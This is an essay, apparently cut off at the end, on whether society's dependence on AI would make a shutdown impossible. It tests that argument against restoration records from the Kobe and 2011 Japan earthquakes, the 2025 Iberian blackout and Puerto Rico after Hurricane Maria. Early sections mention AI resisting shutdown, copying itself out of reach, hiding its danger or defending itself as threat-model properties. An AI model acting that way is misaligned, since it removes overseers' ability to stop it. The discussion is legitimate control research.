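# What recovery after disasters shows about whether AI could be shut down

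## The argument that dependence makes AI impossible to switch off

Many plans for managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that people could stop it if they had to, by halting the development of new systems, withdrawing a dangerous one or cutting the power to all of them. A common objection, the dependence argument, is that by the time anyone wanted to stop AI, society would rely on it too heavily to do without it. Hospitals, banks and power companies would run on it, and switching it off would cause so much disruption that a government would either not try or soon switch it back on. This differs from the worry that an AI system might resist shutdown or copy itself out of reach, because the dependence argument applies even if people are technically able to switch AI off.

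The argument includes a prediction about how people behave, and past events provide some ways to check it. Earthquakes, blackouts, wars and computer failures have disabled systems that whole countries relied on, and governments have occasionally switched such systems off on purpose. Each time, people had to decide what to restore and in what order.

### From Samuel Butler to the present

The argument is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a satirical letter in which Samuel Butler suggested that machines were evolving much as animals do and would end up as the masters of mankind. He urged his readers to destroy every machine, and wrote that if anyone objected that this was impossible, the objection "at once proves that the mischief is already done". But the fact that nobody could give up every machine at once,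 down to the lever and the pulley, does not show that a particular machine would be impossible to give up.

Butler later said that the letter was the first part he wrote of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he reworked it into "The Book of the Machines", a treatise by an imaginary philosopher. The treatise gives a better reason for thinking withdrawal dangerous. The population has grown because of steam power, so without steam there would be far more people than the old methods could feed. The people of Erewhon still destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. They agree on that cut-off only after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, so even this early version of the argument includes a dispute over exemptions.

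The best-known modern version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician whose 17-year bombing campaign killed three people. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and brought it to a wide readership in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). In Kaczynski's account, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better, though nobody hands power to the machines and the machines do not seize it. Meanwhile the systems grow more complex, until people can no longer make the decisions that keep them running. At that stage "turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy called the bombings murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning.

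Butler's philosopher feared that the old methods would produce too little. Kaczynski added the fear that the decisions needed to keep society running would become too complex for human beings to make intelligently. He offered no evidence that this happens, though evidence could settle the question.

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry asked Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI risk, whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. His answer, *Can't we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that make a system hard to unplug, or "un-unpluggable". The system may gain power too fast, hide its danger, have no single point of failure, be able to defend itself, or spread. The remaining property is dependence, which Sourbut compares to a bank being "too big to fail". Removing a system that people depend on damages other things they value, which makes removal less attractive.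 The people who value those things also have a reason to fight the removal, so it becomes unclear who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" are. Sourbut expects attachment to AI companions to create as much pressure against removal as economic need does.

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, took up the same question in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*. He was responding to events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. Newman argues that pressing a stop button would hurt identifiable people, such as shareholders, staff and customers, many of whom work beside whoever has to press it. The benefit, a lower chance of some unknown disaster, is spread over everyone on Earth. Each delay therefore looks reasonable until it is nearly too late. In 2005 the mayor of New Orleans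 put off ordering an evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people were unable to leave.

The Altman affair may not prove much. Newman concedes that the board never gave a compelling explanation, and one reader commented on the essay that this was the whole problem and that a shutdown would work if the people ordering it had an actual reason. Hospitals also didn't depend on Altman. The episode shows that powerful people can force the reversal of a decision that hurts them, and they might well do so whether or not any essential service was at stake.

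Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the argument more carefully. An organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical means to stop an AI system and still find it hard to act because it has no workable alternative. They list dependence and fallback as separate factors. A fallback is another way of delivering the same service while the usual system is off, whether by hand, on paper, with older equipment or with a weaker AI model. On this view, an organisation might use AI for nearly everything and still be able to stop it, provided the fallback exists, the staff know how to work it and somebody has tested the changeover.

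### The premises, and what they bear on

In this argument, a critical service is one whose loss soon endangers life, safety or the working of the state, such as power, water, hospitals, payments or emergency calls.

1. Critical services will come to depend on AI.
2. Societies restore at once whatever critical services depend on.
3. So governments would refuse to shut AI down, or would riddle the shutdown with exemptions, or would soon reverse it.

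An exemption is permission for named users or services to keep a system that everyone else has lost.

A hospital depends on AI in a weak sense if it works more slowly or makes more mistakes without it, and in a strong sense if patients would die without it and nothing else could replace it. Figures on how many hospitals use AI support only the weak claim, but the conclusion that AI is impossible to switch off requires something close to the strong one.

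The argument also moves from dependence on a service to dependence on the system that provides it. After a flood people want water, and few of them care which pump it comes from. If another system can do the same job, which is called substitution, the service continues and the lost system may never return. The argument therefore needs a further premise, usually unstated, that nothing else could deliver the service in time. Butler's philosopher and Kaczynski each gave a reason to believe this, but many people who now repeat the argument give none.

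How much these premises matter depends on what "stopping AI" means. A pause would stop the training or release of new AI models but leave the models already in use running. A hospital would lose nothing when a pause began, so reliance on existing AI gives little reason to think a pause is impossible, unless the pause is so broad that it also forbids security fixes. Companies and governments might still resist a pause for fear of falling behind their rivals, which is a separate objection from dependence.

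A rollback means withdrawing AI models already in use and returning to older models or to none. The argument from dependence applies fully only to a rollback to no AI at all. When older models replace the newer ones, the argument requires critical services to depend on the particular models withdrawn, not just on AI in general. A hospital that managed last year with last year's model can presumably manage with it again, if that model is still available and still works with the surrounding software.

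An emergency shutdown halts running AI systems within hours or days. Sourbut and Newman mainly have this kind of shutdown in mind, and both premises apply directly to it. A few hours is too little time to retrain staff or retrieve old equipment, so only fallbacks that are already in place can help.

### How societies decide what comes back first

Restoration order is the sequence in which lost systems, or groups of users, get service back. Need is only one of the things that determine this order. Even if societies restore at once whatever critical services depend on, a system that came back first isn't necessarily one people could not live without.

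Much of the dependence seen in disaster recovery is a matter of engineering. In *Identification and Classification of Restoration Interdependencies in the Wake of Hurricane Sandy*, Sharkey, Nurre and colleagues reviewed newspaper coverage of the storm, which struck the New York area in October 2012 and at its peak left about 4.7 million customers in New York and New Jersey without electricity. They found 96 reports in which repairs to one system affected repairs to another. In 48 of them, one job could not start until another had finished. The subway, for example, could not run test trains until its power was back. Restoring electricity sometimes depended on other work too. In flooded neighbourhoods, the power company had to wait until someone had inspected the houses' wiring or switched it off.

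Another 20 of the reports described services that could be restored in more than one way. For example, a petrol station could reopen when the grid came back or when someone brought a generator, whichever happened first. Sharkey and colleagues suspect that such cases were much more common than the count suggests, since any operator without mains power can consider a generator. The numbers are rough because several newspapers sometimes reported the same incident. Still, the reports show what a strict technical dependence looks like, and that many apparent dependences have a way around them.

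Officials also draw up priority lists in advance. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) is unusually explicit about who is exempt from planned power cuts during a long national shortage. Network companies divide ordinary customers into 18 blocks of roughly equal demand and disconnect the blocks in turn, nominally for three hours at a time. Protected sites stay connected. A site can qualify because the energy system itself needs it, or because a cut would endanger lives, public health, essential services or national security. It can also qualify on financial grounds alone, if a cut would damage its equipment and repairs would cost at least 10% of the value of its fixed assets. Some other premises keep their power only because they share a circuit with a protected site and engineers cannot disconnect them separately.

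The list also leaves people out. National Grid, which runs local electricity networks in parts of Britain, tells customers that protection is not automatic and that organisations must apply for it. Households on the Priority Services Register, for customers who need extra help, lose power in turn like everyone else. A factory with delicate furnaces may stay connected while someone who relies on a breathing machine at home, and plainly needs electricity more, is cut off.

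After storms, the order in which power returns depends on ease of repair as well as importance. Under Hawaiian Electric's *Storm Restoration Process*, hospitals, the water board, wastewater plants, military facilities and airports come first. But crews also have to repair the main transmission lines before the neighbourhood circuits, and the neighbourhood circuits before the wires to single houses. Underground lines generally take longer than overhead ones. Where a spare circuit exists, engineers can restore a large group of customers at once by switching them to it, so a street may get power back on the first evening simply because one switch serves it.

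Politics also affects which services are restored first. In 2017 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, ran an exercise with New York City's health department about a fictional anthrax attack on Manhattan. *Critical Infrastructure Post-Disaster Restoration & Recovery Prioritization Exercise Workshop* (2017) gives illustrative scores for each service in an area whose residents had already left. Electricity, firefighting and policing scored 1.00, direct patient care 0.94, banking 0.64 and housing 0.32. The planners then adjusted the ranking by dropping two of the power company's sites, because both had workarounds, and by allowing for symbolic importance, with the Statue of Liberty as the example. The organisers described the process as "politically charged", and in a real attack the city's incident commanders would make the final choice in consultation with elected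 officials.

There is also usually no single body in charge. *Interdependent Network Restoration* (Sharkey, Cavdaroglu and colleagues, 2014) observes that the operators of power, water and telephone networks often plan their repairs separately, with little communication. A private power company may prefer to reconnect its own priority customers before it supplies another network's equipment. During hurricane exercises in North Carolina, the researchers saw county emergency managers advise companies on priorities without intervening in their plans. The order of repairs can also change, and *Recovery Priorities*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, allows for new priorities once officials know the damage. The phrase "societies restore at once" therefore covers many decisions by many people, some of them commercial.

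A system may come back first because other repairs depend on it, because it was quick to mend, because its owner applied for protection in time, or because a mayor wanted it. Even when need decides the order, it is the need that remains after people have used their fallbacks. That is why the New York planners could drop two electricity sites while ranking electricity at the top. AI would be extremely easy to restore if the data centres were intact, because an operator can restart a model far faster than a crew can rebuild a substation. Its prompt return would mainly show that restarting is easy, and nobody would find out how people would have coped without it in the third week.

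### Measuring the loss

Engineers have a way of describing an outage that avoids leaning on the order of return. The recovery curve, written Q(t), is the share of normal service available at each moment after a loss. It stands at 100% before the event, drops, and climbs back as repairs or fallbacks take hold. Michel Bruneau and colleagues, writing about earthquakes in 2003, proposed measuring the damage by the area between this curve and full service:

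$$R = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} \left[100 - Q(t)\right] dt$$

Here t₀ is the moment of the loss, t₁ is the moment of full recovery, and R is the resilience loss, so a larger R is worse. If time is measured in days, R is measured in percent-days. A service that runs at half its normal level for four days has a resilience loss of 200 percent-days.

Suppose a water company and a benefits office both lose their AI systems for ten days (the example and its numbers are invented). The water company's engineers know how to run the plant by hand, and after a bad first day they deliver 90% of the normal supply. The benefits office has closed its paper system and cannot pay anyone.

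| Invented example | Water company (good fallback) | Benefits office (no fallback) |
|---|---|---|
| Service on day 1 | 40% | 0% |
| Service on days 2 to 10 | 90% | 0% |
| Resilience loss over ten days | 60 + (9 × 10) = 150 | 10 × 100 = 1,000 |
| Loss for each further day without AI | 10 | 100 |

If technicians can restore only one AI system at the end of day 2, they should start with the benefits office. It has no fallback, so it loses 100 percent-days for each extra day without AI, while the water company loses 10. The benefits office should still come first if water is valued five times as much as benefits, because the water company's weighted daily loss would be only 50. If the water company then waits the full ten days for its AI, it loses 150 percent-days in total, against 200 for the benefits office, although its AI is missing for five times as long.

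Q(t) measures the service, so the water company's curve is still at 90% even though its AI is completely off throughout. A plot of the AI system instead would show a flat line at zero, which a reader might mistake for a catastrophe.

The measure counts every lost percent equally, but the last tenth of a hospital's capacity may be the intensive care ward. Fallbacks are also hard to sustain. After Hurricane Sandy, some mobile-phone masts ran on generators, and crews had to bring fuel before the tanks emptied. Staff who run a plant by hand for nine days may not manage it for ninety, so a curve that stays high at first can drop later.

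### Where disasters differ from a deliberate shutdown

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that an AI shutdown would be deliberate, ordered by people who thought the system was dangerous. Nobody chooses an earthquake, and people in a blackout want the old system back, so the only questions are how soon and in what order to restore it. Measuring resilience loss means counting every hour without the system purely as harm, which is reasonable after an earthquake. In a shutdown, each hour would also provide some protection, which has to be weighed against the harm.

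Some differences between a storm and an AI shutdown would make the shutdown easier to sustain, and others would make it harder. Unlike storm victims, people who fear AI have a reason to put up with hardship, and a government that plans a shutdown can prepare fallbacks and switch things off in stages. But a shutdown, unlike a storm, is someone's decision. Angry citizens would know exactly whom to blame, and that person could end it with a signature. If the danger never showed itself, the case for continuing the shutdown would look weaker every day. Outside help might also be scarce. After Sandy, trucks could bring fuel from other states, but a worldwide shutdown would leave no unaffected region to send anything. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a fallback must be independent of the failure it covers for, which rules out a second copy of the dangerous system and perhaps closely related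 systems.

Disasters are therefore better evidence about what a shutdown would cost than about whether people would bear it. On the question of will, the closest evidence comes from systems that somebody switched off deliberately, such as Japan's nuclear reactors after 2011, and from the withdrawals of AI models in 2026. Four questions make such different events comparable:

1. What came back first? The answer tests the premise about restoration, so long as one also asks why it came first.
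2. What served as fallback? If hand work, older equipment or a substitute kept a critical service going, the service did not depend on the lost system in the strong sense.
3. Who got an exemption? A few narrow exemptions may make a shutdown bearable, and enough broad ones leave it a shutdown in name only.
4. What ended the outage? A repair, a replacement, the passing of the danger and a surrender to pressure can all look the same on a recovery curve, but only a surrender to pressure is the reversal that the dependence argument predicts.

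## Earthquakes in Kobe (1995) and eastern Japan (2011)

Two Japanese earthquakes provide some of the clearest measurements of the order in which services return after a disaster, because the utilities counted how many households were still without each one. The first struck the port city of Kobe at 5:46 a.m. on 17 January 1995. It had a magnitude of 7.3 and killed 4,571 people in the city, according to the City of Kobe's *The Great Hanshin-Awaji Earthquake Statistics and Restoration Progress* (2008). The second, on 11 March 2011, had a magnitude of 9.0 and sent a tsunami into the coast of north-eastern Japan. More than 16,000 people died, and almost 3,000 were still missing a year later.

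*Restoration Processes of Utility Lifelines in the Great East Japan Earthquake Disaster* (Nojima, 2012) compares how electricity, water and piped gas recovered in the two disasters. The number of telephone lines lost in Kobe comes from *公衆電気通信ネットワークの災害対策* by 斎藤, the manager responsible for disaster planning at the telephone company NTT.

| Service | Lost it in 1995 | Days to 90% / 95% / all back | Lost it in 2011 | Days to 90% / 95% back |
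|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.6 million households | 2 / 3 / 7 | 8.91 million households | 4 / 7 |
| Telephone | 285,000 lines (failed exchanges) and 193,000 (damaged cables) | – / – / 15 | 1.52 million lines | 14 / 25 |
| Water | 1.26 million households | 38 / 43 / 81 | over 2.2 million households | 25 / 41 |
| Piped gas | 0.86 million households | 64 / 71 / 84 | 0.46 million households | 35 / 36 |

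Electricity came back within days in both disasters, while water and gas took weeks or months. *Functional Damage and Restoration Processes of Utility Lifelines in the 2016 Kumamoto* (Nojima and Maruyama, 2017) found the same order after a smaller earthquake in 2016, although all three services returned faster.

The later figures in each row slightly overstate the recovery. In Kobe, "all back" excludes 152,000 homes that had collapsed or burnt and could not take gas. In 2011 the gas companies excluded the 12% of their customers hit worst by the tsunami, so "90% back" means about 79% of everyone who had lost gas. Aftershocks in April 2011 also broke water pipes again, and water service did not return to 90% until day 36. Gas was not always the last service restored. Within the city of Kobe, the last water customers waited 91 days, six days longer than the last gas customers. Households reconnected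 to the grid can also still be short of electricity. The 2011 earthquake cut the Tokyo Electric Power Company's generating capacity by about 40%, according to GFDRR's *Knowledge Note 4-1*, written for a World Bank disaster-recovery programme.

### Why electricity took days and gas took months

The most detailed account of the repairs in Kobe is 阪神・淡路大震災調査報告編集委員会's *供給・処理施設の応急復旧* (1999), an engineers' report published by the Architectural Institute of Japan. Kansai Electric, the regional power company, planned to start with its largest substations, but inspectors found them badly damaged, so the company worked outwards from smaller lines that were still intact. By rerouting power, it cut the number of customers without electricity from 2.6 million to about one million in two hours, before its crews could have repaired much. Demand was low at that time of the morning. Part of the system was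 also still running, which made restoring power far easier than it would have been after a complete shutdown.

The remaining repairs were also fairly simple. Most of the network ran overhead, so a crew could see a broken pole from the street and string a temporary line past it. On the worst-damaged streets, the company disconnected the ruined houses and restored power to those around them. Crews finished within a week, except at buildings too damaged to be supplied with power.

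Most of the gas outage in Kobe was deliberate. The high-pressure mains were undamaged, but the low-pressure pipes that run under streets and into buildings broke in 26,459 places, more than half of them in customers' own pipework. As reports of leaks multiplied during the morning, Osaka Gas began to shut off whole districts. It closed the first at 11:30 and the last at 21:00, cutting off 834,000 customers. Smaller local stoppages brought the total to 857,400.

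Turning the gas back on was slow because a single open tap or cracked pipe could fill a room with gas. Crews had to work through six steps:

1. Close the valve at every customer's meter.
2. Seal off a section of the network, usually serving 3,000 to 4,000 customers.
3. Test the pipes for leaks, in places with a camera inside the pipe.
4. Dig up the road and repair the leaks.
5. Inspect the pipes in each home and repair them where necessary.
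6. Open that home's valve.

Osaka Gas expected to reconnect 20,000 homes a day and finish in about six weeks. It reached that rate on only one day. Even with 9,700 people working, it averaged about 8,300 homes a day and took 85 days. Much of the delay came from damage to other systems. Water from broken mains had run into the gas pipes, and crews had to pump it out first. Where the damage was severe and there was a lot of water, crews worked four to five times more slowly than in the easier districts. Rubble and abandoned cars covered the places where they needed to dig, and traffic jams kept them from getting there.

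A service can be restored too early to be safe, even if everybody wants it back. In Kobe, electricity came back before the gas supply. Gas kept leaking from the pipes after Osaka Gas had closed the valves, and the engineers' report mentions cases in which sparks from the returning power started fires.

Water is the clearest example of how the feasibility of repairs can determine who gets service back first, even when need is greater elsewhere. Kobe's waterworks originally planned to restore water first to districts with many residents, victims and medical facilities. The engineers dropped that plan when they discovered how many pipes had broken. They repaired the trunk mains first and then worked through the city in small blocks, because water could not reach a hospital through a broken main. Low pressure also made buried leaks harder to find, because crews locate them partly by sound and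 a weak leak makes little noise.

The same thing happened in Miyagi prefecture in 2011. Two regional water systems there branched like trees, with no loops to carry water around a break. Their large steel mains broke in 16 places in one system and 51 in the other. Crews had to make repairs in order from the source downstream, so towns at the far end waited longest, however urgently they needed water.

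Need still had some influence on the speed of repairs. The recoveries in 1995 and 2011 followed similar curves despite very different damage. Nojima suggests that the public had come to expect at least the pace achieved in Kobe, and that utilities all over Japan sent help to meet that expectation. Demand can bring in thousands more workers, but it doesn't remove the work of digging up pipes to repair them.

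### What people used instead

While the gas was off, Osaka Gas lent out 170,000 bottled-gas appliances and portable stoves, with 1.13 million gas canisters, and set up temporary baths. Kobe relied on tankers, ships and standpipes attached to fire hydrants for water. At the peak, on 25 January, 432 water trucks from other cities, private groups and the armed forces were serving the city. By the seventh week, the city had about 900 temporary taps.

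Important users got special treatment, usually in the form of a backup supply. By mid-February Osaka Gas had given priority service to 120 hospitals, crematoria, waste incinerators and similar sites, of which 15 received piped gas and 105 a substitute fuel. Power companies parked generator trucks at nine hospitals, 42 shelters and five emergency centres. Most of the gas network could therefore stay off despite the exemptions.

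Substitution also worked on a larger scale. The 2011 tsunami destroyed the plant in Sendai that received liquefied natural gas by ship, and 359,000 households lost their gas supply. A pipeline from Niigata, on the other side of the country, survived. After inspecting it, engineers used it in place of the plant to supply the city from 23 March, and two of Sendai's emergency hospitals got gas immediately.

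*困窮したライフライン*, a record of the Kobe disaster by local tax accountants, contains two diaries of daily life while people waited for services to return. One diarist lived on the seventh floor of a block of flats in Nagata ward, where electricity came back on 21 January, water on 10 March and gas on 29 March. Until the water returned, the family fetched it from a neighbour's well and carried it up the stairs because the lift was out of order. When the taps worked again, they heated a bath with a fish-tank heater, which took twelve hours. A week later, a shower truck arrived from Osaka.

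塩野, 宮野 and 小坂 (2000), in *供給系ライフラインの震害による生活支障 (3)*, studied this kind of hardship through a postal survey of the Kobe area that drew 2,756 usable replies. Households generally resumed normal bathing and cooking when the gas returned, and normal laundry when the water returned. But many could cook something, and use their own toilet, well before then, with water they had carried home and another source of heat, such as electricity. About a tenth of households heated their baths with bottled gas, oil, coal or wood, and could bathe as soon as they had water.

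The survey included a measure of hardship much like the resilience loss R, but taken in people's homes instead of on the network:

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i\, n_i$$

Here i is one of five activities (cooking, using the toilet, washing the face, bathing and laundry), dᵢ is how badly the household's ability to do it suffered, from 0 to 10, and nᵢ is the number of days the trouble lasted. A family whose only difficulty was that it could not bathe at all for 73 days would score 730. The study averaged the logarithms of these scores. Converted back, the averages are about 730 for a typical household in Higashinada, one of the worst-hit wards of Kobe, and about 110 for one in Hokudan, a rural town on the island of Awaji.

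Hokudan had serious housing damage too, but 99% of its households used bottled gas and 45% had a well. The comparison is rough, because only 78 households there gave usable answers and water repairs may have been faster than in the city. Still, it fits the idea that people suffer less from the loss of a network when they already own an alternative.

Some backup systems failed. In Kobe, 285,000 telephone lines went dead at the exchanges because mains power was off and the backup batteries and generators had broken or run down. Trucks with generators got the exchanges working again by the next morning. Many hospitals had generators they couldn't use because the generators needed running water for cooling. In 2011 the number of dead telephone lines peaked two days after the earthquake, when backup batteries and generators gave out, so figures from the first afternoon would have greatly understated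 the outage.

### What residents missed most

The accountants' record includes a survey of 877 members of the profession, who listed what had caused them trouble at different times. In the first week, telephones made up 21% of the difficulties they mentioned. Electricity, water and food each made up about 12%, and gas only 5%. Over the first month, the most common difficulties were baths (18%), gas (17%) and water (17%), while electricity dropped below 4%. Over the first six months, transport came first with 38%, but gas and baths together still made up 29%.

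This ranking only partly matches the order in which services returned. Gas ranked low early on and came back late, as one would expect if need set the order. But in the first week people complained about water as often as electricity, and while 90% of households had electricity back by day 2, water didn't reach that share until day 38. Gas was later among the most common complaints for weeks, but its return still depended on how quickly crews could check the pipes.

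Tax accountants are an unusual sample, and they probably needed telephones more than most people did. People with working lines had trouble too. On the day of the earthquake, calls to the Kobe area reached about 50 times the normal peak, and NTT restricted ordinary calls so that emergency calls could get through. The survey also measured trouble rather than need. Electricity was rarely listed because it had been restored, though few people would have called it unimportant.

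A more recent American survey by Shen, Murray-Tuite and colleagues avoids that problem by asking residents of four large cities what they would want restored after an imaginary storm (*Resident recovery priorities for activities and services after a hypothetical hurricane*). Health services and food generally ranked high. One group, younger people with flexible jobs and their own backup power, put employment and banking first. Age and type of work may explain some of that, but it would make sense for people with backup power to worry about other things.

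### What the gas shutdown adds to the dependence argument

Hundreds of thousands of households went without water or gas for more than a month after the earthquakes. This contradicts the premise that societies restore at once whatever critical services depend on, if "at once" means quickly. But slow repairs are only weak evidence about whether a government would keep a system off when it could easily switch it back on.

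The Kobe gas shutdown is better evidence because part of the delay was a choice. Crews found damage to the indoor pipes in fewer than 2% of the homes they set out to reconnect. Nearly everyone else was waiting for repairs in the street or for someone to confirm that their pipes were sound. Osaka Gas could have saved time by skipping the house-by-house checks. When it fell far behind schedule, it reorganised its crews, and it added teams to look for new leaks after reconnection, but it kept the checks. So a company can withhold for months a service that people badly want, because the service might be dangerous.

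AI would be a harder case in at least one respect, because if a government shut down an AI system over a suspected danger, there might be no visible damage and no agreed test for turning it back on. In Kobe, people could see the fires and knew that leaking gas burns, and a crew with a detector could confirm that a pipe was safe.

People in Kobe also had a lot of help. Electricity returned within a week, which gave them another way to heat food and water, and supplies arrived from cities that the earthquake had not damaged. Nearly 237,000 people used the city's shelters at the peak, and researchers suspect that the loss of water, gas and power drove some of them there and made others ill. People also became less patient. Total calls to Kobe's waterworks fell as the taps came back on, but calls per household still without water rose, and more and more of them were complaints.

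## Blackouts in Puerto Rico (2017) and Iberia (2025)

After the Kobe earthquake, people managed for weeks without piped gas partly because their electricity was back within days. Electricity is harder to do without because many substitutes for other services run on it. The blackouts in Iberia and Puerto Rico show how much the effects of losing power depend on the length of the outage. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their grid power, and nearly everyone had it back by the next morning. On 20 September 2017 Hurricane Maria knocked out the whole grid of Puerto Rico, a US territory of about 3.3 million people, and the last neighbourhoods did not get power back until August 2018.

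### How Spain and Portugal restarted from zero

The Iberian grid collapsed at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time from a combination of causes. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, describes a chain reaction in Spain in which high voltage caused generators to disconnect, and their loss raised the voltage further. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) puts the number of people affected at nearly 60 million.

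Engineers cannot simply switch a dead grid back on. Most power stations need electricity from outside to run their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Engineers call a restart without outside power a black start. It often begins at hydroelectric plants, where opening a gate to let water through takes very little electricity. Supply and demand also have to match from moment to moment. If a station picks up too many customers at once, its generators slow down and safety devices disconnect them.

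Spain combined black starts with help from abroad. The steps overlapped, but ENTSO-E (2025) and the Spanish government inquiry published by La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, record roughly this sequence:

1. Take power from neighbours. At 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, engineers re-energised a line from France into the Basque Country. They added a line from Morocco at 13:04 and another French line, into Catalonia, at 13:35.
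2. Start hydroelectric plants that need no outside supply. Several had begun the process by about 13:30.
3. Build islands, which are small stretches of grid that run on their own, with just enough customers attached to match their generators.
4. Use the islands to start larger stations. The first thermal unit joined at 15:14. By 03:09 the next morning 31 were running.
5. Join the islands together, which is safe only when their alternating currents are in step. The Basque island joined one in the Duero valley at 17:49 and the Catalan one at 19:53.
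6. Reconnect customers in blocks, each small enough for the available generators to carry.

By 15:30, Spain had eight electrical islands, or separately powered parts of the grid, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). Some islands failed. The Moroccan line cut out at 14:34, and engineers had to restart the southern island. The first customers, near the French border, got power back at 13:07, but most of the country waited until late evening or the early hours of the next day.

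| Time in Spain | Share of expected demand restored |
|---|---|
| 13:07 | under 1% |
| 16:30 | 8% |
| 18:30 | 16% |
| 20:30 | 35% |
| 22:30 | 48% |
| 00:00 | 61% |
| 02:00 | 78% |
| 04:00 | 87% |
| 07:00 | 99.95% |

If we draw straight lines between all the readings in the government's data, the resilience loss is about 42 percent-days, equivalent to a ten-hour total blackout. Public announcements made the recovery sound further along than it was. At about 17:00, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, announced that power was back in areas of ten regions (Red Eléctrica, 2025), but half an hour later only 12% of demand had returned. By 04:00 the next day, every substation on the main grid was live, but 13% of demand had still not returned.

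Portugal's only land border is with Spain, so at first it could not import power from a working neighbour. It had two plants under contract for a black start, a hydroelectric station at Castelo de Bode and a gas-fired one at Tapada do Outeiro. Both failed at least once, but one succeeded at 16:11 and the other at 17:26. INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* describes how engineers reconnected customers around these plants, at first in steps of about 5 megawatts, enough for a few thousand homes. The restart sped up after 18:36, when Spain could send power across the border, and Portugal's main grid was complete at 00:22 Spanish time.

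The comparison gives some idea of how much outside help matters. At 16:30, France was supplying 1,375 of the 1,905 megawatts that Spain had restored. By 01:00, Spain no longer needed French power.

### Who came first

REN (2025), the Portuguese grid operator, promised priority to hospitals, security forces, airports, railways and roads, but explained that supply would return first around the two power stations and then spread to neighbouring areas. A hospital far from both stations had to wait for the grid to reach it, much as Kobe's hospitals had to wait for the water mains.

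Spain's nuclear plants were among the first to get power back, although they produced none of the electricity for the restart. Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues (2025) report in *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* that the four reactors in operation shut down safely and that emergency generators kept their cooling systems running. By 14:46 every nuclear plant had an outside supply for its essential equipment, when less than 8% of the country's demand had been restored. So a system can be among the first to get power back because it is dangerous without it, even if nobody is waiting for what it produces.

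Customers got their electricity back well before the old mix of sources returned. Before the collapse, solar panels covered about 60% of Spain's demand. During the restart, gas-fired output rose from about 5 gigawatts to about 12, and at noon the next day solar plants delivered only about half of what forecasters had expected.

Several problems slowed the restart. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's final report, lists six areas of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, where attempts to restart from local plants failed. Engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas instead. Some of the plants were legally required to be able to start without outside power. Rooftop solar systems that nobody could control made the small islands of restored power unstable. Distribution companies could not operate some substations remotely, so crews had to drive there,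 and telephone links between control rooms and crews broke down. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years. It also recommended that grid operators and key generators have voice links that work for 24 hours without the public network.

### What held for a day

Electric trains had no fallback, so they stopped where they were, and Spanish emergency services rescued about 35,000 passengers. Traffic lights also went out.

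Mobile networks failed more gradually. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw its traffic from Portugal fall by half at once and by about 90% within five hours, compared with the week before. Its traffic from Spain was down about 60% at first and later about 80%. Internet routers in homes and offices lost power immediately. The later decline probably came largely from batteries running down in people's devices and at the mobile masts.

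Payments survived at the centre and failed at the edges. The Bank of Spain said that electronic banking was working adequately on backup systems, but many cash machines were dark, and shops without power or a signal could take only cash. Data centres had a similar experience. Operators reported that their generators had kept the computers running, though many of the people who normally used those computers could not reach them. (A government that wanted to stop AI by cutting grid power to data centres would have to deal with the generators as well.)

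Hospitals kept emergency and intensive care running on generators and postponed routine operations. This was enough because power returned before most of them had serious fuel problems. Patients at home had less protection. In the Galician village of Taboadela, three members of one family died from the fumes of a generator they had apparently been using to power a breathing machine. A national recovery curve that reaches 99.95% in less than a day doesn't measure the harm to people whose backup power lasts only an hour or who have none.

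### Eleven months in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria destroyed or damaged most of Puerto Rico's power lines. The largest power stations were on the south coast and most customers were in the north, so crews had to rebuild long lines across the mountains. The public power company, which was already bankrupt, was slow to ask utilities on the US mainland for help. It instead hired a small contractor from Montana, then cancelled the contract after a public outcry.

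| Time after the hurricane | Power restored |
|---|---|
| One month | about a fifth of normal generation |
| Three months | 55% of customers |
| Six months | about 93% of customers |
| Eleven months | all but 25 customers, according to the power company |

The first figure is not comparable with the others because, until the end of December, officials published only the amount of electricity generated, which looked better than the number of customers connected. When they first published both, generation was nearly 70% of normal, but 45% of customers still had no power.

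Centro Médico, the main public hospital complex in San Juan, was among the first sites to get grid power back. Water pumps and the airport also had priority, and San Juan generally recovered before the mountain towns. The US Army Corps of Engineers installed hundreds of generators at hospitals, pumping stations and other public buildings. Families who could afford a generator bought one. Others ran a cable from a neighbour's, and some kept insulin on ice.

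Hospitals also had generators, but these needed a steady supply of diesel. About a week after the storm, federal officials said only 11 of the island's 69 hospitals had fuel or grid power. There was diesel on the island, but blocked roads, a shortage of drivers and phone outages made it hard to deliver. The generators began to break down, since many were built to run for only hours or days at a time.

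Dialysis patients were in particular danger. About 6,000 people on the island needed treatment, usually three times a week, with machines that use electricity and large amounts of clean water. Some clinics cut sessions from four hours to three to save fuel. The small island of Vieques lost its dialysis centre, and patients had to fly to the main island for each session.

### Counting the deaths

The government's original death toll was 64. Two studies in 2018 used different methods, and both found that the real number was far higher.

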